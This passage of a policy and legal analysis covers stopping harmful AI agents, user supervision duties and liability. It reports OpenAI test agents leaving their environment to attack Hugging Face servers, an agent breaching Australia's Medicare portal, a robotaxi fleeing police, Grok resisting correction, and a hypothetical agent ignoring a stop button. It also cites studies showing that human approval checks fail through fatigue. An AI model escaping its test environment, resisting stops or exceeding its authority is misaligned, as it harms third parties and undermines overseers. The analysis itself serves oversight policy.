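Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it with ordinary security measures, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later and disclosed it publicly on 21 July. Neither OpenAI nor any public authority helped stop the intrusion.

It is unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have let the government step in. The agents were taking part in a structured test, which would exclude the incident under the bill's exception for red-teaming. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an attack on another company's servers does not fit that definition. Stating in the bill that the exception ends when a system leaves its test environment would resolve this.

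California's reporting law makes a similar exception for tests. Even a report might not have led to a stop. Perez notes that the Californian and New York laws do not specify what the office receiving a report should do with it, or ensure that the office has the expertise and authority to intervene.

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia had no binding AI statute, but a halt power would have made no difference during those months because officials did not know about the breach.

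Hugging Face could act quickly because it was monitoring its own systems. However, this kind of defence protects only the party that uses it, and the agents can still try another target.

### Bills to block dangerous models

By mid-September 2026, congressional committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

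Three stronger proposals existed by 4 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published as a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

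None of this is law. Like the AI AGENT Act, each of these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

Blocking a model's release is also different from stopping an agent. Regulators who examine a model beforehand can keep a dangerous one from reaching anyone, which avoids the disruption of withdrawing it later. But they cannot foresee every tool and account that customers will connect to it. A model that passed every test might still run a recruitment agent that rejects everyone with a career break, and someone would have to stop that agent after it had started work.

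### How often anything stops a harmful AI system

Perez tried to measure how often AI systems are stopped, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on 1,400 incidents and answer the same questions about each: whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether something else could have. Perez resolved their disagreements by reviewing them personally or applying rules set in advance, then dropped 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

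Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80%. In the other 241, people and institutions did most of the stopping.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

For example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. A security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and carried on with its patrol, so the study counts this as a case without a stop. The mall withdrew its robots a few days later, but the study does not count withdrawals made after the harm is over.

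That rule makes the 80% less alarming than it sounds, because many harms are over in seconds, before any authority could interrupt them. The database also contains only publicly reported incidents. If a bank's software blocks an agent's suspicious payment and nobody loses money, the case will probably never appear there. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of all malfunctioning AI systems are stopped. The low number of automatic cut-offs is doubtful for the same reason, since these stops are the most likely to work without being reported.

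Within the database, though, the result is fairly robust. In 80% of cases, the two models gave the same answer about what, if anything, had stopped the system. When Perez counted only the incidents that both models coded identically throughout, the share without a stop was 83%. Perez also treated doubtful cases as having a stop, and treating them as having no stop would raise the figure to about 86%.

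### Whether law or technology was missing

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a means of stopping the system but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something needed for it was missing. Perez classified the missing element as legal in 506 of these and technical in 126. In the legal cases, the system could be stopped in practice, but nobody had the authority to require it. One example is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Courts could easily have stopped consulting it, but no institution was responsible for suspending it when evidence of racial bias emerged.

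This part of the study is much less reliable. The two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60% of cases, which is 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often disagreed about companies that could have switched off their own product but had no duty to. One model might classify such a case as an unused stop and the other as a missing legal power, and both readings are reasonable. There is no measure of agreement on whether a gap was legal or technical.

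Agreement between the models does not guarantee that they were right, either, because two models from competing companies can make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which both had agreed and changed the coding in five. The sample was deliberately weighted towards difficult and serious cases, so this does not show that a fifth of the whole dataset is wrong.

The largest problem is a rule that made the coders treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content spreading on online platforms as legal gaps, because the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Someone else might call the gap technical, because nobody can reliably detect such content before it spreads. Perez tested the rule's effect by reversing the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement between the coders. If all of them became technical, the legal share fell from 80% to 68%. But the coders had also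 applied the rule themselves, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 were technical instead, the legal share would drop to about 41%. The claim that the gap is usually legal therefore depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes.

For agents the pattern is the opposite, and the deepfake rule does little to explain it. In 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was absent for an agentic system, the missing element was technical. Perez uses "agentic" for any system that pursues an objective over several steps with little supervision, which includes driverless cars. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. Six cases are too few to conclude much about an agent that books trips, particularly as the coders found autonomy one of the hardest things to classify. Perez had not planned this comparison and presents it as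 exploratory.

A stop button does not help a system recognise danger. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky, killing the driver. The car had brakes but lacked the technology to recognise the danger in time. An agent that has misread an instruction poses a similar problem.

Agentic systems were nevertheless stopped more often than others, in 32% of their 120 incidents compared with 18% for systems without such autonomy. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. The result is consistent with the finding about missing technology, which covers only incidents in which nothing stopped the system. Systems actively resisted being stopped in only two of the 1,213 incidents. A Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer,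 and the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The database snapshot dates from May 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Perez concludes that the law should require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and should give an authority the power to order them to do so. This power would extend to cloud companies and others that host models or carry agents' requests, which no current AI law covers. Each order would have to identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons, expire after a short time unless renewed, and set conditions for resuming. Those affected could have the order reviewed promptly.

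A narrow order is also more likely to be upheld in court. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended all deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded, and the government had to withdraw it and issue another. An order to shut down every agent built on a particular model because one of them had emptied a bank account would be open to the same objection.

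## Reasonable control by users

A user watching her agent can often stop it long before a public authority hears of a problem. The duty of reasonable control would require her to supervise it as well as can fairly be expected, but China's May Opinions do not specify how much supervision is required. The European Union has enacted a more detailed duty, applicable from December 2027, for organisations that use high-risk AI systems. The United Kingdom has enacted rules for people in self-driving cars, although much of the regime still depends on further regulations.

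### Five parts of control

Control over an agent has five parts: setting limits, watching, approving, intervening and reporting. The traveller sets limits when she caps the trip at 1,000 euros and connects one calendar instead of all her accounts. She watches by following the agent's progress on her screen or reading its log afterwards. She approves by deciding whether the agent may carry out a plan or a single action. She intervenes when she corrects the agent, stops it or withdraws its permissions, and she reports when she tells the provider, her bank or an authority what went wrong.

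These parts take very different amounts of effort on her part. A spending cap takes a minute to set and still works while she is asleep, but watching the agent takes her attention for as long as it runs. Every part also depends on what the product lets her see and change.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that users must exercise much of their control over an agent before and after it acts. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she saves little time. If she only reviews general patterns now and then, she may learn too late that the agent has discussed unpublished results with a journalist. They propose that she write down in advance the rules the agent must follow and the situations in which it must consult her, then read the logs and revise the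 rules. She would still intervene in real time, but mainly in the situations she has specified.

This is a realistic division of effort for a busy professor, but its weakness is that she has to foresee what matters. A human secretary learns over months which correspondents are sensitive, and she can ask him whether he has understood. Baum and colleagues accept that she cannot rely on either with an agent, so she has to spell out things she has never had to put into words.

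### A consumer, a small firm and a bank

No law sets out what each kind of user should do. The table suggests what would be fair, given what each can usually see and change.

| | The traveller | A five-person design firm | A bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Pick a spending cap and accounts from the options offered | Also give the agent its own company card with a low limit | Enforce limits in its own systems and negotiate others with the provider |
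| Watching | Read alerts and a short summary | Have one person check the log each week | Run automatic monitoring day and night |
| Approving | Decide on large or irreversible purchases | Also decide on important messages to clients | Put trained reviewers at fixed points |
| Intervening | Press stop or disconnect an account | Also block the company card | Cut the agent off without the provider's help |
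| Reporting | Tell the provider and her bank about an error she notices | Also tell the clients affected | Investigate, then tell the provider and any regulator concerned |

The traveller cannot test the model, change the program or negotiate the contract. It is fair to expect her to choose a spending cap if the product asks for one in plain words, and to respond to a clear warning, but not to find one bad entry in a log of several hundred.

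A bank can redesign its workflow around an agent. IMDA describes how Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the banking group OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents extract figures from tax and property documents, write a draft and check it. They start only when a set workflow calls them, and they cannot accept a client or make a credit decision. Staff review the work at critical points and approve the final memo.

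The small design firm is the difficult case. Its agent can lose a client's files or send a confidential design to the wrong person, so the firm exposes outsiders to more risk than the traveller does. But it probably bought the same product on the same terms, and it has no security team. A single standard for all businesses would be too strict for the design firm or too lenient for the bank.

### The case for a duty on users

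The usual argument for the duty is that users choose the task, benefit from it, and can often intervene soonest. Baum and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that a person who had the chance to take precautions should have to answer for what her agent does, even if she was not at fault.

If an agent takes 300 steps an hour, or one every 12 seconds, a user who needs 20 seconds to check each step properly would spend 100 minutes checking each hour of the agent's work.

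Users do choose the task, but this supports holding them responsible for less than it seems to. The traveller chose to have a trip booked and chose which accounts to connect. She did not choose the 214th step, when the agent took a card number from an old email, and she had no reason to expect it. Her choice is a good reason to hold her responsible for the limits she could have set, but not for every step the agent took within them. Choosing the task is also a weak reason to hold an employee responsible for an agent that her employer told her to use.

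The user also benefits from the agent, and that benefit does not shrink as the agent gets faster. However, the provider benefits too, through fees and sometimes data. Benefit is a reason to make someone contribute to the cost of harm, which is a question of liability. A duty to supervise makes sense only for someone who can prevent the harm, and benefiting from the agent does not show that the user can.

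The premise about intervening soonest depends most on speed. Only the traveller knows that her meeting has been cancelled, so she can stop a pointless booking before anyone else would think to. But she is badly placed to catch a technical fault in one of 300 steps. She usually cannot act within the 12 seconds, while a spending limit at the bank or an automatic check in the agent's program can.

Critics could object that the duty shifts blame from companies that design agents to people who lack the means to supervise them. A provider could show the traveller 300 approval requests, record 300 clicks and later argue that she consented. The objection is convincing against a duty to approve or watch everything, but less so against a duty to use a control that the provider has supplied. That duty can be fair, but only if the provider has explained the control and made it easy to reach. If the traveller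 then receives the message "Your agent is about to spend 4,000 euros. Stop it?" and ignores it for a day, she has had a fair chance to prevent the loss.

### What users of deployed agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how people supervise agents. The company analysed millions of interactions with its own models, many of them in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting.

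People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of the agent's work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

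Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. This is plausible, but people's reasons for interrupting make it less reassuring. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. A higher rate of interruption shows that people were present, but not that they would have caught a dangerous action. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

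People supervised agents less closely on harder tasks. Using data from other companies' agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex. The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. At 300 steps an hour, an agent would take 225 steps in 45 minutes.

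An agent can reduce the burden on users by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it. This helps only if the agent stops at the right moments, and Anthropic did not establish whether Claude Code does.

Most of the actions were harmless, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This supports focusing user approval on a few actions. But the company relied on its own model to classify the actions, could not see what happened in its customers' systems, and drew nearly half its sample from software engineering. A travel or banking agent would probably take irreversible actions more often.

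A small count in Amplifying's *Coding Agents* also suggests that people often accept agents' work without checking it. It covered 230 agent-written changes that established software projects accepted in May and June 2026. The record showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of them, though someone may have read the code without recording it.

### Whether approval catches a dangerous action

Anthropic has also tested directly whether people notice a bad request, as reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run, even if the tester approved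 it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. A separate classifier that automatically reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and missed six that testers had refused.

The 13.6% is probably too low for people protecting their own work, since the testers used a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose. The fall from 17% to 5% is better evidence of fatigue because every tester worked under those same conditions, though people who had already answered 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest anyway. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the automatic check the default. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude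 Code*, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that the check still misses 11% of dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

In records of ordinary use, users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. The approval rate alone proves little, since most requests are harmless, and users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Still, the difference suggests that users consider plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands.

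Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two modes, so differences in the kinds of work they were doing may explain some of the gap.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for individuals and small teams. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A law that defined reasonable control as approving every action would require the method that performed worse in this experiment. A user who leaves a well-tested check switched on may be taking more care than one who clicks through 300 requests. But the check belongs to the provider, so it would be odd to treat its failure as a lapse in the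 user's supervision.

### Article 26 and the organisations that use AI

Article 26 of the EU AI Act imposes the most detailed duty enacted so far on those who use AI systems. It applies to deployers of high-risk systems, such as the employer using the recruitment agent. Its text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, covers all five parts of control, though unevenly.

The employer must follow the provider's instructions, choose trained overseers and support them, and monitor the agent on the basis of the instructions. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative, which is one way of setting limits. Article 26 does not require anyone to approve each action.

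The employer might notice that the agent is marking down everyone who took a career break. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market-surveillance authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months, which could help a rejected applicant who complains a few months after the decision.

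Read literally, the duty to suspend use applies when using the system according to its instructions may create a risk. An employer that ignored the instructions would breach another part of the article, but the suspension duty would not clearly require it to stop using the system. The article also sets no deadline for suspending use and no conditions for resuming it.

Article 26 gives the provider considerable influence over the employer's duties. If the instructions require a trained person to review every rejection within an hour, an employer that doesn't do so could breach the Act, even if no one could review them well at that speed. The employer keeps some freedom to organise its own staff and resources. But the blame-shifting objection applies here too, because a provider can instruct the customer to compensate for a weakness in the product instead of fixing it.

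The article makes no exception for small firms, although the measures they take need only be "appropriate". However, a financial institution that complies with the internal-governance rules in EU financial law counts as having met the monitoring duty, and it can keep the logs with its other regulatory records. A five-person firm using the same recruitment agent has no existing compliance system to rely on.

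Article 2(10), in the July 2026 text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts individuals from these duties when they use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". This is sensible for a parent who uses an agent to plan a family holiday, since nobody would expect them to keep logs for six months. The exemption is harder to defend if the parent uses an agent to rank applicants for a job as a nanny. That is probably still a personal activity, but the applicants have as much to lose as those who apply to a company. The word "purely" also makes it unclear whether the exemption covers a freelancer who uses one agent for both client meetings and holidays.

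The exemption removes the individual's duties as a deployer but leaves the provider's in place. If the provider had to build in a stop control, the parent would still receive one but would have no duty under the Act to use it.

### The person in a self-driving car

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, once the state has approved a car as able to drive itself safely, the person inside no longer has to supervise the driving. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that each approved vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for the way it drives.

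The Act calls a person a user-in-charge if she is in the vehicle and in a position to take control while its self-driving feature is engaged. Under *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the part of the Act on offences, she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives during that time. For example, she is not guilty if the car runs a red light.

The user of a self-driving car keeps the duties that she can still perform while the car drives itself. According to the UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, she must stay awake and in the driving seat, hold a licence and be fit to drive. She need not watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, but not her phone. She can commit an offence by turning on self-driving when a competent and careful user would see that the car's condition made it dangerous. She is also responsible for unpaid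 tolls and for where the car is parked if she leaves it. She loses her immunity if she tampers with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it should not.

The car can hand the driving back to the person in charge through a transition demand, an alert that gives them a set time to take over. Under section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must set requirements for these alerts. So far as reasonably practicable, anyone who may legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive the alert and have enough time to take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally during that time, give a further alert when it runs out, and handle the situation safely if the person does not respond.

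If the user fails to take over, she becomes answerable for the driving once the time allowed for this has ended, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response. The Act does not fix the length of this period. The international rules on automated lane-keeping give drivers at least ten seconds, and the government has asked for evidence on whether to set a figure.

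The Act also lets a user keep her immunity if the authorities suspend the car's authorisation and she could not reasonably be expected to know. But she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and had not missed a valid transition demand.

These rules are largely untested, so it is not yet clear how well Parliament's division of responsibility works. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported in July that the first significant parts of the Act to take effect concerned permits for passenger services, and that much of the wider framework still awaited secondary legislation.

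The division would suit AI agents in one important respect, because it ties the user's duty to a warning that she can notice and act on. She would not have to keep watch, which the evidence suggests is what people do worst. However, excusing her from watching depends on testing the system first, and no authority has tested the trip-booking agent to a standard comparable to the car's. The user of a car is also sitting in it, while the traveller may be on a plane or asleep when her agent needs a decision, so ten seconds to respond would be useless to her. On the other hand, an agent often has an easier safe response than a car at motorway speed, since it can usually hold off buying anything.

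### Singapore's advice on supervising the supervisors

Singapore launched IMDA's voluntary framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Its premise is that people remain accountable but that continuously supervising every agent is impractical at scale.

The framework recommends human approval for payments, permanent deletions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users could add their own thresholds, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. Tencent's coding agent, one of the case studies, explains complex commands in plain language, for example by telling a developer that a line of code will copy a database without changing it. For the riskiest actions, an organisation could require the reviewer to write down a reason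 before answering.

IMDA also advises organisations to check whether reviewers are still paying attention by recording how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything automatically or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Either could explain the 97% approval rate in Claude Code. An organisation could find out which is true by occasionally inserting a harmless but obviously wrong request, as Anthropic's vendor did. A bank could do this every month, but the traveller has nobody to test her, which is another reason not to make her safety depend on constant attention.

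IMDA suggests that the system refuse the action by default if a supervisor cannot be reached. It also prefers software-enforced limits over instructions that the model may misapply. Both suggestions protect people who are tired or absent.

IMDA's advice on end users is less convincing. Organisations should tell them what the agent can do, how it handles their data and whom to contact if it malfunctions. That is useful, and employees should get training as well. But IMDA also gives the example of asking users to check all the information an agent provides. Few customers of an AI travel agent would do that, and many could not. If a court treated such a notice as defining reasonable control, a provider could pass most of the risk to its customers just by including the notice.

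### What a workable standard would specify

A standard would have to list what the provider must supply before the user has any duties. For a consumer product, this should include a spending limit that the software enforces, a readable record, a way to withdraw permission and a stop control. If one of these is missing, the user should not be at fault for failing to use it. More demanding duties, such as monitoring and trained reviewers, should depend on whether the user can change the system and how much harm the agent can do to others, not simply on whether the user is a business.

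The standard would also have to identify the decisions that a person must make. Large payments, permanent deletions and sensitive messages are obvious candidates. For most other work, the user could approve a plan and a set of limits, and the agent would need her approval to exceed them. The traveller, for example, might approve a flight and a refundable room for under 1,000 euros, and the agent would have to ask her again before buying a non-refundable ticket.

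Section 7 of the UK Act offers a good model for the request. The traveller's phone should show an alert that she can distinguish from routine messages, with the price, the consequence and the deadline for her answer. The time allowed should fit the decision, perhaps several hours for a flight and a few minutes for a taxi. Meanwhile, the agent could keep comparing prices but not make a purchase. It would send a second alert near the deadline and, if she still did not respond, would not buy the ticket.

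Refusal is not always the safe default. An agent that renews a user's car insurance could leave her uninsured if it does nothing while she is in hospital. The standard should let her choose the default for such tasks in advance, and should require the provider to explain what will happen if she does not choose.

Once a user knows of a problem with an agent, they should have to act within a reasonable time, by stopping the agent or telling the provider. Deciding when a user ought to have known is harder. A clear alert on an individual's phone should count as notice after they have had a fair chance to see it, but a single line in a long log should not. A bank that monitors its logs automatically could fairly be held to a higher standard, because its software can read that line.

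The UK Act puts much of the burden of proving what happened on the person in the car. For an AI agent, it would make more sense to put that burden on the provider, because it usually has the record of what it sent the user, when it sent it, and how she answered.

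## Liability when an agent exceeds its authority or is not stopped

When an agent causes a loss, its user and its provider may each argue that the other should pay. Courts can settle these disputes without a statute on AI agents, using contract law, negligence, product liability and consumer protection. A provider that expects to be held liable has a reason to let users revoke an agent's authority and to offer a working stop control, even where no law requires either. But negligence and product liability mainly protect people from injury and damage, so they often give little help to a user who has only lost money.

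### Three versions of a cancelled weekend

Suppose the traveller books a private weekend away with a friend, and the travel firm's agent buys a flight for 620 euros. The friend cancels at 10:02. At 10:20 the agent pays a hotel 310 euros and a sub-agent books an airport car for 60 euros. As in the earlier timeline, the bank checks the agent's key with the server that issued it, but the car service does not.

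In the first version, the firm offers no way to withdraw permission. The traveller looks for one, then emails customer support, which answers the next day. In the second, she presses "stop" at 10:03 and sees a confirmation that the agent has stopped, but it carries on. In the third, both controls work. She had asked for a refundable room, but at 10:05 she gets a clear alert that the agent will pay for a non-refundable one at 10:20 unless she objects. She reads it and does nothing.

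She has to pay for the flight in every version because she authorised it. The hotel and the car service can probably hold her to their bookings too, either because the agent had apparent authority or because a court would treat it as her tool. The dispute is therefore about whether she can recover up to 370 euros from the travel firm.

Her best claim is usually under her contract. A 2019 EU directive requires digital services sold to consumers to do what the contract promises and what consumers can reasonably expect, taking the provider's public statements into account. If the service falls short, she can demand a fix, a lower price or an end to the contract, and national law determines any compensation. The failed stop button is a clear breach. In the first version, she would have to show that consumers can expect a way to revoke permission. It helps her a little that most agents in the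 AI Agent Index had a documented stop control, but stopping an agent is not the same as revoking its permissions.

EU rules on unfair terms make it hard for the firm to avoid liability through its standard terms. American courts enforce clauses limiting liability more readily, so an American customer might be bound by a very low cap on what the firm owes her.

### Negligence and lost money

A claimant suing in negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her foreseeable harm.

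The traveller would first have difficulty establishing a duty of care, because an unwanted hotel bill is a purely financial loss. American courts generally do not allow negligence claims for such losses, with exceptions for some special relationships, and German law has a similar restriction. A patient who received an overdose from a hospital agent that nobody could stop would not face this difficulty, because the injury would be physical.

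A court decides whether there was a breach by asking what a reasonable provider would have done. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which involved a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B < PL. Suppose a revocation function would cost the travel firm 200,000 euros a year and, without it, one in 100 of the firm's 100,000 customers would lose 310 euros each year. The expected annual loss is 100,000 × 0.01 × 310 = 310,000 euros, so a reasonable firm would build the function. With 20,000 customers, the expected loss is only 62,000 euros, and the firm would not be negligent under this test if it left the function out.

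Courts rarely have such exact figures, so they also look at technical standards and common practice, but common practice is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for lacking working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm, although most tug owners did not supply them. A provider therefore cannot excuse a missing stop control just by pointing to competitors that lack one.

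Causation depends on whether the loss would have happened anyway. If the traveller had been able to revoke permission at 10:02, the bank would have refused the hotel payment, but the car service would still have accepted the sub-agent's key. The missing control therefore cost her the 310 euros for the hotel. To recover the 60 euros for the car, she would have to show that a careful firm would also have told the sub-agent to stop.

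Her own fault matters most in the third version, where the agent disregarded her instruction and she ignored the alert. Suppose a court let her claim proceed and found her 70% responsible. Courts in some American states would award her 30% of the loss, or 93 euros. Courts in most states would award nothing, because most states bar claims by people who were at least half at fault, or in some states more than half, and a few bar claims by anyone who was at fault at all. German law also divides a loss according to each side's contribution. Under contract law, she might lose the whole claim because she could have prevented the loss with one tap.

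In the first version, the firm could argue that she should have phoned her bank. That argument is weak in the second version, because the firm had given her reason to think the danger was over.

### The Air Canada ruling

An early Canadian case suggests a way around the restriction on financial loss. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the matter to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

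Air Canada denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument in February 2024. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages plus interest and fees. It did not blame him for failing to check the answer against the linked page.

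The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which covers financial loss from relying on a careless false statement. Such a claim fits the second version of the trip well, because the firm's screen falsely confirmed that the agent had stopped and the traveller relied on it by not calling her bank. It does not fit the first version, in which the firm made no such statement. The ruling also has limited weight, since it does not bind other courts and the chatbot only gave information and did not buy anything.

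### Product liability

Product liability lets a person harmed by a defect in a product recover compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software as a product, including software that runs on a provider's servers. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must pass the necessary national laws by that date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

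A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the provider to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the provider fails to disclose that evidence, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, such as a stop button that does nothing, caused the damage. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update while the software remains under its control.

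The traveller cannot use the directive to recover her 370 euros, because it entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not for purely financial loss. If the agent had ignored the stop button and deleted her family photographs, she could claim the cost of recovering them, although a freelancer could not do the same for files used for work. The provider cannot exclude this liability by contract, but a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the claimant's fault contributed to the damage.

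In the United States, state courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of a companion chatbot to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. American product liability law also generally excludes purely financial loss.

### The FTC and false promises

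The FTC can act without waiting for a customer to sue. Its governing statute prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 its chair, Andrew Ferguson, explained how he thinks this applies to agents. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson objected to companies describing agents as if they were people in order to avoid liability. He compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do, and said that audit trails show what really happened.

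These were remarks at an event, so they do not bind a court or create a rule. The comparison also does not settle which party is responsible. A company that tells its recruitment agent to reject candidates is clearly using the tool, but it was the traveller who told the travel firm's agent to book a trip. To hold the firm responsible, the FTC would have to focus on what the firm sold her.

A firm is easiest to hold liable if it made a false claim. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" at the FTC, which has cut back cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that mislead consumers about those capabilities. Advertising a stop button that does not work is clearly misleading in this sense. A firm that never offered a stop button has made no false claim, so the FTC's approach gives cautious firms some reason to promise less.

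A promise can also be implied, as the FTC said when explaining a proposed policy on AI companies that distort outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that markets its agent as "always under your control" but provides no way to stop it.

If there was no false claim, the FTC would have to show unfairness, which means a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Small losses to many customers can add up to substantial injury, but a customer who ignores a clear alert could have avoided her loss. Ferguson has read this test narrowly. In 2024 he dissented from an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the FTC withdrew the order at the end of 2025.

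The security incidents of summer 2026 have made the agency more active. Zweifel-Keegan reports that it has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety evaluator METR. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents and incidents in which agents left their test environments.

The table gives the probable result for the traveller's 370 euros.

| Rule | No way to revoke | Stop function failed | Warning ignored |
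|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, with EU consumer law | Firm pays for the hotel, if consumers can expect such a control | Firm pays, probably for both bookings | She bears most or all of the loss |
| Negligence | She usually bears the loss, because it is purely financial | Firm pays, if the court accepts a misrepresentation claim | She bears most or all of the loss |
| EU product liability | She bears the loss | She bears the loss | She bears the loss |
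| FTC enforcement | Action unlikely without an express or implied promise | Firm may face an order, but she may get no refund | Action unlikely |

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

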